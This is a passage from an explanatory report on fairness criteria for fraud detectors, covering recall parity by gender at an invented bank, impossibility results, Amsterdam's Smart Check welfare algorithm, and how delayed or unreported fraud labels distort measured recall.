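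If a refund rule like the British one applies, with a £100 excess on each scam, the 300 missed scams in each group leave women and men each £30,000 out of pocket. The bank refunds the remaining £90,000 to women and £30,000 to men. Under this rule, recall reflects what customers lose, and VDR reflects what the bank loses. Without the rule, VDR reflects what customers lose.

The rule in this example is simpler than most. In practice, some victims get no refund, and banks may repay large losses less readily than small ones. Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026) reports that, before the British rule, banks reimbursed 73% of cases but only 60% of the money lost. Banks therefore tended to repay larger losses less often or less fully. Under a scheme like that, a VDR gap between women and men would matter more to customers than the excess alone suggests.

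### Genuine payments blocked

Customers run into false alarms far more often than missed frauds, about ten times as often at the invented bank.

Most false alarms are a nuisance, but some are much worse. A shopper whose card is declined when buying a watch can come back tomorrow, while a parent whose card is declined at a pharmacy or a petrol station at night may be in real trouble. The usual false-positive rate counts both errors equally. Kamalaruban and colleagues distinguish essential from luxury purchases and want the people affected to have a say in what counts as fair.

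*Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (Ramnarayan, 2018) adapts equal opportunity to loans by counting the harm that mistakes do. Refusing a poor applicant who would have repaid is worse than refusing a rich one, since the same sum matters more to someone with little money. The method groups people with similar incomes and gives more weight to mistakes about the poorer groups.

The same idea works for blocked payments. Suppose that 30% of the false alarms on women's cards and 20% of those on men's cards block essential purchases, and that blocking an essential purchase is five times as bad as blocking any other.

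| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on essentials | 1,125 | 900 |
| Other false alarms | 2,625 | 3,600 |
| All false alarms | 3,750 | 4,500 |
| Weighted total | 8,250 | 8,100 |

Women have 750 fewer false alarms than men but slightly more weighted harm. Their weighted harm is higher only if blocking a payment for essentials is more than about 4.3 times as bad as blocking another payment, and nobody has a precise figure for that ratio. A bank could at least report false alarms on food, medicine, fuel and rent separately, because it already knows what kind of business each payment goes to.

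It's hard to know which customers can cope with a mistake. A customer whose card is blocked can still pay if they have a second one. Ramnarayan's method needs a good estimate of how much a mistake harms each person, and the amount of data it requires grows roughly exponentially with the number of characteristics that matter. A bank would also have to judge how needy its customers are, which many of them would dislike.

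The argument also counts against recall parity itself, which is fair only if a missed fraud is about equally bad for both groups. If women at a bank have smaller savings than men, the same £200 theft does more harm to a woman on average, at least until the refund arrives. Equal recall would then leave women with more harm per fraud, and a harm-based criterion would require higher recall for women.

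The law does less for customers whom a bank blocks by mistake than for those it fails to protect. The draft EU regulation would require a bank that blocks a card to give specific reasons and review the block within two business days, so someone whose card is blocked on a Friday evening could be without it until Tuesday. The bank couldn't charge for refusing a payment on suspicion of fraud, and customers would get free access to a human during business hours. But the draft treats a refused payment order as never received, so the rules on liability for late and failed payments don't apply. Since the bank would have to pay if it ignored good reasons for suspicion, blocking would usually be safer for the bank. This may protect victims better but also cause more false alarms.

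### Official figures on victims

Official statistics on fraud victims don't easily show whether women or men are worse protected. For England and Wales, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) used a survey of the public to estimate that there were 3.8 million incidents of fraud in the year to March 2019, and found that victimisation varied little between demographic groups. *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026), which the government published in March 2026, presents later ONS work covering the year to March 2025. The ONS found that disabled people had higher odds of being victims than others, after adjusting for age, sex, income and several other characteristics.

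In the survey, victims also had no contact with the offender in 79% of fraud incidents in the year to March 2025. The share was 90% for bank and credit account fraud and 68% for consumer and retail fraud. So for most frauds on bank accounts and cards, any difference between women and men is unlikely to come from who is easier to persuade. It might come from where they shop or how they store their card details.

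Many figures on fraud losses are available, but they don't separate women from men. The EBA and ECB report records €2.5 billion in fraudulent bank transfers and €1.3 billion in fraudulent card payments for 2024, and breaks fraud down by payment type, country and who bore the loss. The British regulator's data cover claims, refunds and rejections. In Ireland, customers bore €84 million of the €112.7 million that providers recorded as fraud losses in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

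Even a perfect count of female and male victims wouldn't be enough to calculate recall, because only the bank knows which frauds it stopped. Suppose thieves attack 0.30% of men's payments, of which the detector catches 70%, and 0.18% of women's, of which it catches only 50%. Both groups would suffer 90 undetected frauds per 100,000 payments, even though the detector served women much worse.

A rise in the share of people who fall victim to fraud doesn't show whether recall has fallen. More than 10% of people in Ireland reported being a victim of fraud in 2025, up from 3.9% in 2019, according to The Irish Times' *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says* (2026). Irish banks may have got worse at catching fraud, or may have got better while attempts grew even faster.

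### What each side can conclude

Suppose a bank catches 60% of the fraud on women's cards and 70% of the fraud on men's. A woman who banks there has good reason to check her statements and turn on payment alerts, because the detector misses four in ten frauds on women's cards. She can't conclude from the gap that she is more likely than a man to find a missed fraud, or that she should switch to a bank with no gap. A bank that caught 50% for both genders would pass the recall parity test but protect her less. If she is choosing a bank, women's recall is more useful to her than the gap, and the bank's record on refunds may matter more than either. Women's recall is still an average, and her own protection depends on how she shops.

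A recall gap shows the bank where its score is weak, but the bank can't assume that its ordinary efforts to reduce losses will close the gap. Catching 100 of the missed frauds on women's cards would close it and save about £5,000, since those frauds average £50. Catching 100 of the missed frauds on men's cards would save about £10,000 and widen the gap. A bank that pays the refunds and considers only its own losses will therefore work on men's cards first. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which banks want to catch the expensive frauds and cardholders care most about not having essential payments refused.

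A regulator has good reason to ask questions when a recall gap is large and well measured, but the gap alone doesn't show that women lose more money or that anyone intended to treat them worse. The regulator should ask for the numbers of frauds, missed frauds and false alarms by gender, the sums involved, and the share of claims that the bank refused. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) already makes British firms report claims, refunds and reasons for rejection. Adding the claimant's gender would show whether women and men get their money back equally often, though the regulator would still need the banks' records to calculate recall.

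## Recall parity compared with other fairness measures

An auditor who has a bank's counts of frauds, missed frauds and false alarms by gender can calculate several fairness measures besides recall parity. The measures can give different results because each compares women and men over a different set of payments. The table shows the main ones for the invented bank.

| Measure | What must be equal | Women | Men | One way to satisfy it |
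|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall parity | Share of frauds caught | 60% | 70% | Catch 100 more frauds on women's cards |
| Predictive equality | Share of genuine payments flagged | 0.75% | 0.90% | Raise about 750 fewer false alarms on men's cards |
| Equalised odds | Both of these shares | 60% and 0.75% | 70% and 0.90% | Catch 100 more frauds on women's cards with only about 750 more false alarms |
| Precision parity | Share of flags that are fraud | 13.8% | 18.9% | Raise about 1,180 fewer false alarms on women's cards and still catch 600 frauds |
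| Demographic parity | Share of all payments flagged | 0.87% | 1.11% | Flag 1,200 more payments on women's cards |
| Calibration | Share of payments that are fraud, at each score | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores | Correct the scores themselves |

Unlike recall parity, which covers only fraud victims, predictive equality covers only honest customers. The bank could satisfy predictive equality by flagging about 750 more genuine payments on women's cards instead of 750 fewer on men's. This would also catch slightly more fraud against women. In the earlier calculation with equal FP ratios, the detector caught 550 frauds on women's cards with 2,750 false alarms. At the bank's actual threshold, it catches 600 with 3,750, which is 20 more false alarms for each extra fraud caught. Further frauds would probably take more than 20 false alarms each, so 750 more false alarms would catch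 at most 37 more frauds, bringing women's recall to about 64%.

The bank therefore cannot meet equalised odds unless it gets a better score for women's payments or makes worse decisions about men's.

Precision parity means that a flag is equally strong evidence of fraud whoever holds the card. This matters to customers whose payments the bank has stopped and to the investigators who have to phone them. But if the bank reached precision parity by changing thresholds until the FP ratios were equal, the recall gap would grow from 10 points to 18, as calculated earlier.

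Even a perfect detector would fail demographic parity, because fraud is more common on men's cards. But an auditor can check demographic parity without knowing which payments were fraud.

Calibration applies to the score, before anybody sets a threshold. In the notation used earlier, with R for the score, a score is calibrated by gender if

Pr{F = 1 | women, R = r} = Pr{F = 1 | men, R = r} = r, for every score r

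If a score is calibrated and 1,000 payments on women's cards score 0.2, about 200 of them should be fraud, and the same should be true for men. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) summarises the moral case for calibration and for equal error rates, two attractive aims that conflict. If a score isn't calibrated, two people with the same score carry different risks, so a decision based on it is less justified for one group than for the other. Equal error rates rest on the idea that people who are alike in the relevant respect, such as having been defrauded, should get the same treatment.

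### Why the bank can't have them all

The reason is already in the formula that linked the FP ratio to the base rate. Write p for the base rate, replace the FP ratio with (1 − precision) ÷ precision, which equals it, and solve for the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

If recall and precision are the same for women and men, only the base rate can differ on the right-hand side. Suppose the invented bank caught 70% of fraud for each gender with an FP ratio of 5. On women's cards, where the base rate is 0.2%, it would catch 700 frauds with 3,500 false alarms and wrongly flag 0.70% of genuine payments. On men's cards, where the base rate is 0.3%, it would catch 1,050 frauds with 5,250 false alarms and wrongly flag 1.05%. Honest men would have their payments stopped 1.5 times as often as honest women, because thieves attack men's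 cards more often.

With a better score for men, the bank could lower their false-positive rate to 0.70% and still catch 70% of the fraud. Men would then have 3.3 false positives per fraud caught instead of 5, so precision would be 23.1% for men and 16.7% for women. When base rates differ between groups, at least one of recall, false-positive rate and precision must also differ, unless the detector never raises a false alarm or never catches a fraud.

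Elzayn and Goldin credit this result to Alexandra Chouldechova (2017), who proved it for yes-or-no decisions, and to Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), who proved a version for scores. It explains a dispute about COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. According to Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak's *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026), the tool's designers aimed for equal precision, but a later study found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants.

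The theorem rules out exact equality, but an auditor may accept approximate equality. The gap between 0.70% and 1.05% is 0.35 percentage points, which would easily pass an absolute limit of 0.05 but fail a normalised one. Elzayn and Goldin also cite a 2023 study by Andrew Bell and colleagues, who found that allowing small violations can make it feasible to satisfy several criteria at once, especially with an accurate model.

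#### Equal shares and equal errors

Bargh and colleagues, who work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, examined a different pair of measures, demographic parity and equalised odds. The share of a group's payments that a detector flags is

share flagged = p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate

If recall and the false-positive rate are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

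difference in share flagged = difference in p × (recall − false-positive rate)

If two groups have the same recall and the same false-positive rate, the detector flags them at the same rate only if their base rates of fraud are equal or recall equals the false-positive rate. A useless detector that flagged 1% of payments at random would have a recall and a false-positive rate of 1% in every group, so it would satisfy both recall parity and demographic parity.

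The size of the conflict between equalised odds and equal selection rates depends on the base rates. In the paper's invented mortgage example, 33% of one group and 10% of the other repay on time. A model with a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 30% for each group selects 43% of the first and 34% of the second. If the invented bank had a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.90% for each gender, it would flag 1.04% of payments on women's cards and 1.11% on men's, a difference few people would notice. But precision would be 13.5% for women and 19.0% for men. So for card fraud, equalised odds conflicts more seriously with precision parity than with equal selection rates.

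The result matters more for benefit checks. Bargh and colleagues point out that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing selection shares when an organisation uses profiling to choose people for investigation, but doesn't explicitly mention error rates. Groups can have equal selection shares but unequal error rates, or the reverse. The Swedish agency's equal-treatment procedure also started from shares and had this weakness.

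### Adding up the unfairness

Elzayn and Goldin go beyond the impossibility theorem by working out how much unfairness must remain and where it can go. They assume a score that is calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. Let G = 1 stand for men and Y = 1 for fraud. Their identity is

δ_B + δ_C = MSE × (P(G = 1 | Y = 1) − P(G = 1 | Y = 0))

δ_C adds up the differences between the groups' fraud rates at each score, so it measures miscalibration by gender. δ_B adds up the differences between the groups' average scores among payments with the same true outcome, so it measures something close to a violation of equalised odds. MSE is the score's mean squared error, the average of the squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine). The bracket is men's share of the frauds minus their share of the genuine payments. Elzayn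 and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

If the groups have different base rates and the score isn't perfect, the right-hand side of the identity isn't zero, so the left-hand side can't be zero either, as in the impossibility theorem. The identity also implies that an adjustment that leaves the MSE unchanged can only move unfairness from one place to another, and that a more accurate score reduces total unfairness.

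A version for yes-or-no decisions replaces the score with the share of frauds among flagged payments (16.7% at the invented bank) and among passed payments (0.086%), which gives an MSE of about 0.0022. Men suffer 60% of the frauds and make about 50% of the genuine payments, so the budget, which splits into four parts, is 0.0022 × (0.60 − 0.50), or about 0.00022.

| Gap between men and women | Size of the gap | Share of the budget |
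|---|---|---|
| Precision | 5.1 points | 56.1% |
| False-positive rate | 0.15 points | 28.0% |
| Fraud among passed payments | 0.01 points | 11.4% |
| Recall | 10 points | 4.5% |

The recall gap looks by far the largest, but it makes up less than 5% of the budget because the identity weights each gap by the number of payments behind it, and only one payment in 400 is fraudulent. A regulator who relied on "total unfairness" would conclude that the bank need not worry much about fraud victims.

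The name is misleading in another way. If women and men had the same base rate, the budget would be zero however unequal their recall was, because a higher share of fraud among the payments the bank passed for women would cancel out their lower recall. Elzayn and Goldin acknowledge that gaps in opposite directions offset each other in the identity, and that it doesn't determine which unfairness is acceptable. The identity is most useful for checking where a proposed fix shifts unfairness.

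They tested it on COMPAS and three other standard datasets. Models that used more information were more accurate and had less total unfairness, as the identity predicts. Most of the ready-made fairness methods they tried lowered one kind of unfairness but raised another, and increased total unfairness by making the model less accurate. In one experiment, they penalised a model when its average score for people who reoffended differed between two groups. Equal averages are the closest equivalent of recall parity for a score. Raising the penalty reduced the difference but increased miscalibration and total unfairness.

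### Frauds that look like ordinary spending

None of this shows that a recall gap is unfair. Step 2 of the argument for recall parity was that defrauded customers have the same claim to protection whatever their gender. One can accept this and still deny that recall should be equal. Perhaps women and men are entitled only to the same treatment on the same evidence, and some frauds leave much less evidence than others.

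Suppose the invented bank's customers suffer two kinds of fraud. Some frauds are obvious, such as a burst of purchases on another continent, while others look like ordinary spending, such as a grocery order at the usual time of day. For both women and men, the detector catches 90% of the obvious frauds and 40% of the ordinary-looking ones.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Glaring frauds caught | 360 of 400 (90%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
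| Ordinary-looking frauds caught | 240 of 600 (40%) | 240 of 600 (40%) |
| All frauds caught | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 1,050 of 1,500 (70%) |

These are the bank's original totals, including the 10-point gap. The detector has higher recall for men only because they suffer more of the fraud that is easy to catch.

The score could be perfectly calibrated as well. Suppose the flagged payments have two scores, 0.375 and 0.071. The higher score goes to 960 payments on women's cards, of which 360 are fraud, and 2,160 on men's cards, of which 810 are fraud, so the fraud rate is 37.5% for both. The lower score goes to 3,390 payments for each gender, of which 240 (7.1%) are fraud. The scores below the threshold can be calibrated too. This bank then uses one threshold, a given score corresponds to the same fraud rate for women and men, and the detector is equally good at each kind of fraud for both. It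 still fails recall parity, predictive equality, precision parity and demographic parity.

If thieves commit 500 fewer glaring frauds against men next year, men's recall falls to 60% and the gap disappears, even though the bank has done nothing and men are better off. Recall depends on both the bank's decision rule and the mix of cases it is applied to, so a change in either can open or close a gap. Bargh and colleagues make a similar point about base rates, that even a model that ignores group membership entirely can be unfair by some measure purely because of the people it is used on.

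This is a strong objection to treating a recall gap as proof of bias, but it doesn't answer the complaint of a woman whose fraud went undetected. Although the bank treated men and women alike for each kind of fraud, she had a 60% chance of being protected, compared with 70% for a man. If the bank promises to protect its customers, the protection they get is surely relevant to whether it treats them fairly.

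Whether a fraud looks ordinary to the detector depends on the information the bank chose to collect. A bank that knew which device placed the grocery order might find it as suspicious as the purchases abroad. Calibration doesn't show that the bank collected enough information, because a calibrated score can be nearly uninformative. If 0.2% of payments on women's cards were fraudulent and the bank gave every payment on a woman's card a score of 0.002, the score would be perfectly calibrated for women, but the bank would never flag any of their payments. Hardt and colleagues' argument that the decision maker should bear the burden of a poor score applies fully to such a bank.

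An auditor can test the case-mix explanation by comparing recall within each kind of fraud. Totals alone aren't enough because different causes can produce identical counts, as Hardt and colleagues pointed out in 2016. If the detector caught 50% of ordinary-looking frauds for men and 35% for women, the mix of cases couldn't explain the whole gap. The comparison needs enough frauds of each kind, and the kinds have to be defined sensibly. If a bank treated "fraud at shops used mainly by women" as its own category, it could attribute almost any gap to case mix.

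Even when the mix of cases explains the whole gap, the bank can narrow it. If better data raised its detection of ordinary-looking fraud from 40% to 60%, recall would rise to 72% for women and 78% for men. The gap would shrink from 10 points to 6, and nobody would lose protection. Step 2 is therefore still a reason to care about the gap and to work on the frauds behind it, but it doesn't show that a bank with a gap has favoured men.

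### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to choose a fairness measure in advance and build a fraud detector around it. Smart Check (*Slimme Check*) scored applications for social assistance, the benefit for residents without enough to live on. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to city investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. Because this is a punitive setting, equal opportunity would call for equal false-positive rates.

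The city gave reporters unusual access. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the reporters wrote tests, and officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals. The city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, so the figures are a little uncertain.

#### The measure the city chose

The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) includes a decision tree, developed at the University of Chicago, for choosing a fairness measure. The user first decides whether to compare the shares of people selected or the errors, then whether the outcome records can be trusted, then whether the intervention is punitive or assistive. Recall parity is on the assistive side, for programmes that can help only a small fraction of those in need. The punitive side has three measures based on false positives: the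 false-positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong (1 minus precision), and the share of the whole group that is wrongly flagged.

The tree is a useful guide, but it has no branch for a card payment, where a flag helps victims and inconveniences honest customers. It also lists recall parity and equal false-negative rates as separate options, although they are the same condition, because the false-negative rate is 1 minus recall.

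For Smart Check, the city chose to compare the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the share of flags that were wrong as too focused on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports published the results for the first version of the model, comparing Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. A flag counts as "correct" if the application needed investigating, even if there was no fraud. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

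| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False-positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Base rate | about 47% | about 60% |
| Recall | about 44% | about 59% |

Dutch applicants fared worse only on the share of wrong flags. The higher recall for non-Dutch applicants was a burden on them, as higher recall was for women in the Swedish case.

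The city's measure, the share of each group that is wrongly flagged, can be equal for two groups whose false-positive rates differ. It equals the false-positive rate times the share of the group's applications that needed no investigation, which was about 40% for non-Dutch applicants and 53% for Dutch ones. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.70% of each group, the city's test would have shown perfect equality. But the false-positive rate would have been about 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation would still have been more likely to be flagged. With card fraud the two measures are almost identical, because nearly every payment is genuine.

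#### The first bias

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, then tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

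These biases arose even though nationality and gender were not among the model's 15 inputs, which included past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file.

The city also tested its own caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. They had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

#### Reweighting

The city tried to correct the bias by nationality, but not the one by gender, by reweighting the training data. Each past case gets a weight, and cases with larger weights have more influence on the model. The usual formula, as Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give it, is

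weight = (group's share of all cases × outcome's share of all cases) ÷ share of cases with both that group and that outcome

Suppose half of the past cases concern Western nationals and half non-Western nationals, and that 40% of the first and 60% of the second needed investigating. Overall, 50% did. If group and outcome were unrelated, 25% of all cases would be Western cases that needed investigating, but only 20% are, so each of those gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 0.20, or 1.25. A non-Western case that needed investigating gets 0.25 ÷ 0.30, or 0.83. For cases that needed no investigation, the two weights are swapped. In the weighted data, half of each group's cases needed investigating. Amsterdam adjusted the weights of the same four kinds of case in the same directions.

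Reweighting pushes a model toward demographic parity, whichever fairness measure its developers intended. Ionescu and colleagues ran 3,000 simulations in which 7–14% of each group had the outcome the model was meant to detect. Reweighting narrowed the gap between the groups' miss rates. But when the group with the higher base rate was a minority, about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more of that group's cases. Its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, while overall accuracy hardly changed. That would be levelling down in a disease test or a card-fraud detector, but in a welfare-fraud check it would benefit the group, whose members would face fewer investigations.

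In Amsterdam's tests the method seemed to work, since the model now wrongly flagged nearly the same share of Western and non-Western applicants. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false-positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls this trade-off between definitions of fairness mathematically guaranteed, which is right if the model's accuracy stays the same. But a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, as Elzayn and Goldin's identity implies.

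Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned before the launch that equality by migration background wouldn't guarantee equality for, say, women with a migration background. In the city's internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead.

#### The bias against women

Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications in a pilot that ended in the summer of 2023. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Both biases had reversed since the first version. The city had also wanted fewer and better-aimed investigations, but according to Lighthouse Reports' analysis, the number of investigations rose and the share that found something barely changed.

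More than half of the training cases had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. A model trained on such data will overestimate the risk of ordinary applications, so the threshold of 0.56 sent too many of them to investigators. A higher threshold could have solved that problem, but nobody has satisfactorily explained why the biases reversed.

The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favorable account. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The performance finding is hard to reconcile with the account from Lighthouse Reports, which says the model fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

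"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the gender bias result. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a 22% relative difference. The standard error of that 2.2-point gap would be about 1.6 points, so chance could easily have produced it. A 22% difference would be statistically significant only if the model wrongly flagged at least about 18% of the men. But a test too small to detect such a difference gives little reassurance to a city that had promised to rule out discrimination.

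#### The decision to stop

In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate. De Zwart had recommended this earlier that month, arguing that the model hadn't proved useful enough to justify the risk. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had asked the city to drop the project in March 2022. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that scoring everybody was therefore disproportionate. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to test and improve the model. The city council agreed to the decision to stop in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

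*Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of Dutch government algorithms, marks Smart Check as out of use. When last edited in September 2025, it still contained the pre-pilot claim that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics.

Stopping the model didn't remove the bias against women, because applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, told the reporters that going back to the caseworkers was also a decision, though it had been treated as if it weren't one. By June 2025 the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on caseworker bias.

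## Unknown fraud and unknown gender

Each recall figure for the invented bank is a share of all the frauds on women's cards (1,000) or men's cards (1,500). We know those totals only because the example is invented. A real bank can count the frauds its investigators confirm and the ones customers report, but it has no record of the rest. It also has to know its customers' genders, and many firms that run fraud detectors don't.

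### Where labels come from

A payment usually gets a fraud label in one of two ways. Either an investigator phones the cardholder about an alert and learns that they didn't make the payment, or the cardholder notices the payment and complains. If the bank then takes the money back from the shop, the reversal is called a chargeback, and it may be how the shop or its payment company first learns of the fraud. Any payment that nobody disputes counts as genuine.

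Fraud labels depend on customers' habits. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out that some people rarely look at their card statements, which leaves frauds in the data marked as genuine. Customers also dispute genuine payments, for example because they forgot or regret a purchase.

The number of fraud cases used to calculate recall also depends on the bank's standards for accepting a claim. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud on Brazil's instant payment system, uses figures in which customers contest 0.030% of payments and the refund scheme accepts 0.0056% as fraud. An auditor who calculated recall over contested payments would therefore divide by more than five times as many cases as one who used accepted payments. The simulator's designers use the accepted figure and say that the true amount of fraud is unknown.

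### Labels that arrive late

In the real card-fraud system studied in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the bank had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. Other labels take months to arrive. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the delays for payments made in April and May 2026 through the payments company Ant International. Of the fraud labels that had arrived by late October, about 66% came within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60, 94% within 90 and 98% within 120. These figures exclude fraud not reported by then.

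Reporting delays alone can create an apparent recall gap. Suppose a detector catches 600 of 1,000 frauds for each gender and customers eventually report all of the missed ones. After 30 days, women have reported 320 of their 400 missed frauds and men 200 of theirs. Recall then appears to be 600 ÷ 920, or 65%, for women and 600 ÷ 800, or 75%, for men. A few months later, when customers have reported the rest, recall is 60% for both.

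Women might report sooner because more of them had turned on payment alerts. *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), a survey of victims, found that people who learned of the fraud through a notification did so significantly faster than those who saw it on a statement.

An auditor whose fraud labels arrive as late as Ant's should wait about four months before calculating recall, but by then the bank may have changed its detector and fraudsters may have changed their methods. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period" and estimates that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

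### Frauds that nobody reports

Waiting doesn't reveal frauds that customers never report. Suppose again that women and men each suffer 1,000 frauds and the detector catches 600 for each group, but women report 90% of the missed frauds and men only 60%.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual frauds | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Frauds caught | 600 | 600 |
| Missed frauds that customers report | 360 | 240 |
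| Frauds the bank knows about | 960 | 840 |
| True recall | 60% | 60% |
| Measured recall | 62.5% | 71.4% |

The detector serves women and men equally, but the audit finds a gap of 9 points in men's favour. Women look worse protected because they are better at reporting fraud. Both figures are also too high, since every unreported fraud makes the detector look better. If r is the true recall and q is the share of missed frauds that customers report, then

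measured recall = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) × q)

The same arithmetic can hide a real gap. In the invented bank's table, the detector missed 400 frauds for women and 450 for men. If these counts include only reported frauds, each group's true recall also depends on how many missed frauds went unreported.

| Share of missed frauds reported | Women's true recall | Men's true recall | Gap in men's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
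| Everyone reports 100% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 10 points |
| Everyone reports 60% | 47.4% | 58.3% | 11 points |
| Women 90%, men 60% | 57.4% | 58.3% | 1 point |
| Women 60%, men 90% | 47.4% | 67.7% | 20 points |

Underreporting doesn't affect the gap much if it is the same for both genders, but a difference in reporting can create a gap, hide one or double it. The invented bank's gap would vanish if women were about 1.56 times as likely as men to report a missed fraud. An auditor can publish this ratio next to the gap so readers can judge whether such a large difference in reporting is believable.

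### Whether women and men report differently

The evidence on whether men and women report fraud at different rates is thin and conflicting. In a June 2022 survey of 1,008 British fraud victims, reported in Which?'s *Fraud falls 13% but remains most dominant crime*, 23% of the men but only 14% of the women had told the police. If about half of the victims were women, a difference this large would very rarely arise by chance. But a police report doesn't give the bank a label, and few victims make one. In the Home Office's *Public attitudes to cyber crime and fraud* (2025), 39% of victims had told their bank, 8% had told the police and 36% had told nobody. These figures also include victims of computer viruses, who have little reason to tell a bank. Published figures on reports to banks don't seem to separate women from men.

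American complaint data suggest the opposite. According to Seehafer News, an analysis of scam reports to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation, found that women were twice as likely as men to report losing money, and also much more likely to report scams that were only attempted. Women may be defrauded more often, but a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, which didn't rely on complaints, found a smaller gap, with about 1.7 million female and 1.4 million male victims of financial fraud, a ratio of 1.2. The difference may mean that women complain more readily, though the two sources cover different frauds.

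Japanese figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* cites police data in which women make up 65.3% of fraud victims over 65, but in its own tests men were more vulnerable to scams. Perhaps vulnerable men are less likely to report being defrauded, or perhaps more older women than men are at home when fraudsters call.

Other differences between victims are better documented. In the Which? survey, 37% of victims aged 18 to 24 told their bank, compared with 60% of those aged 65 or over. If those rates applied to missed frauds and the detector caught 60% of fraud in both age groups, measured recall would be 80% for the younger group and 71% for the older group. Anderson (2021), in *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*, found no significant effect of age in American surveys, but found that people with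 more education complained more often. Many victims also don't think of themselves as victims. Maher and Engle (2024), in *Knowing is half the battle*, found in a sample of 540 Americans that victims who saw themselves as victims were more likely to report.

For stolen cards, the problem may be fairly small. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Personal Fraud* found that 93% of card-fraud victims in 2023–24 had notified a bank or been notified by one. If the bank's alerts reached 60 of every 100 victims, then 33 of the other 40, or 83%, must have come forward themselves. If that 83% was an average of 90% for women and 75% for men, a detector with a true recall of 60% for both would appear to catch 62.5% of fraud against women and 66.7% against men, a false gap of about 4 points. The survey also misses people who never noticed the fraud.

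Only 54% of scam victims had been in touch with a bank, News Of The Area reported from the same survey. The rates for women and men could therefore differ much more for scams than for stolen cards, so a recall gap for scams deserves more suspicion.

*Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* compares the people who complained about fraudulent companies with the companies' actual customers, and finds that heavily black and Hispanic areas complained substantially less than their share of victims would predict. A bank could use the same design to check whether women and men report fraud at different rates. If police seized a list of a fraudster's victims, and half of the bank's customers on it were women but women had made 60% of the reports, women would have reported 1.5 times as often as men. Such lists are rare, however, and cover only the schemes that police have uncovered.

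### The selective labels problem

Researchers call this kind of missing data the selective labels problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) defines it as the lack of observed outcomes under one of the possible decisions, such as rejecting a loan applicant.

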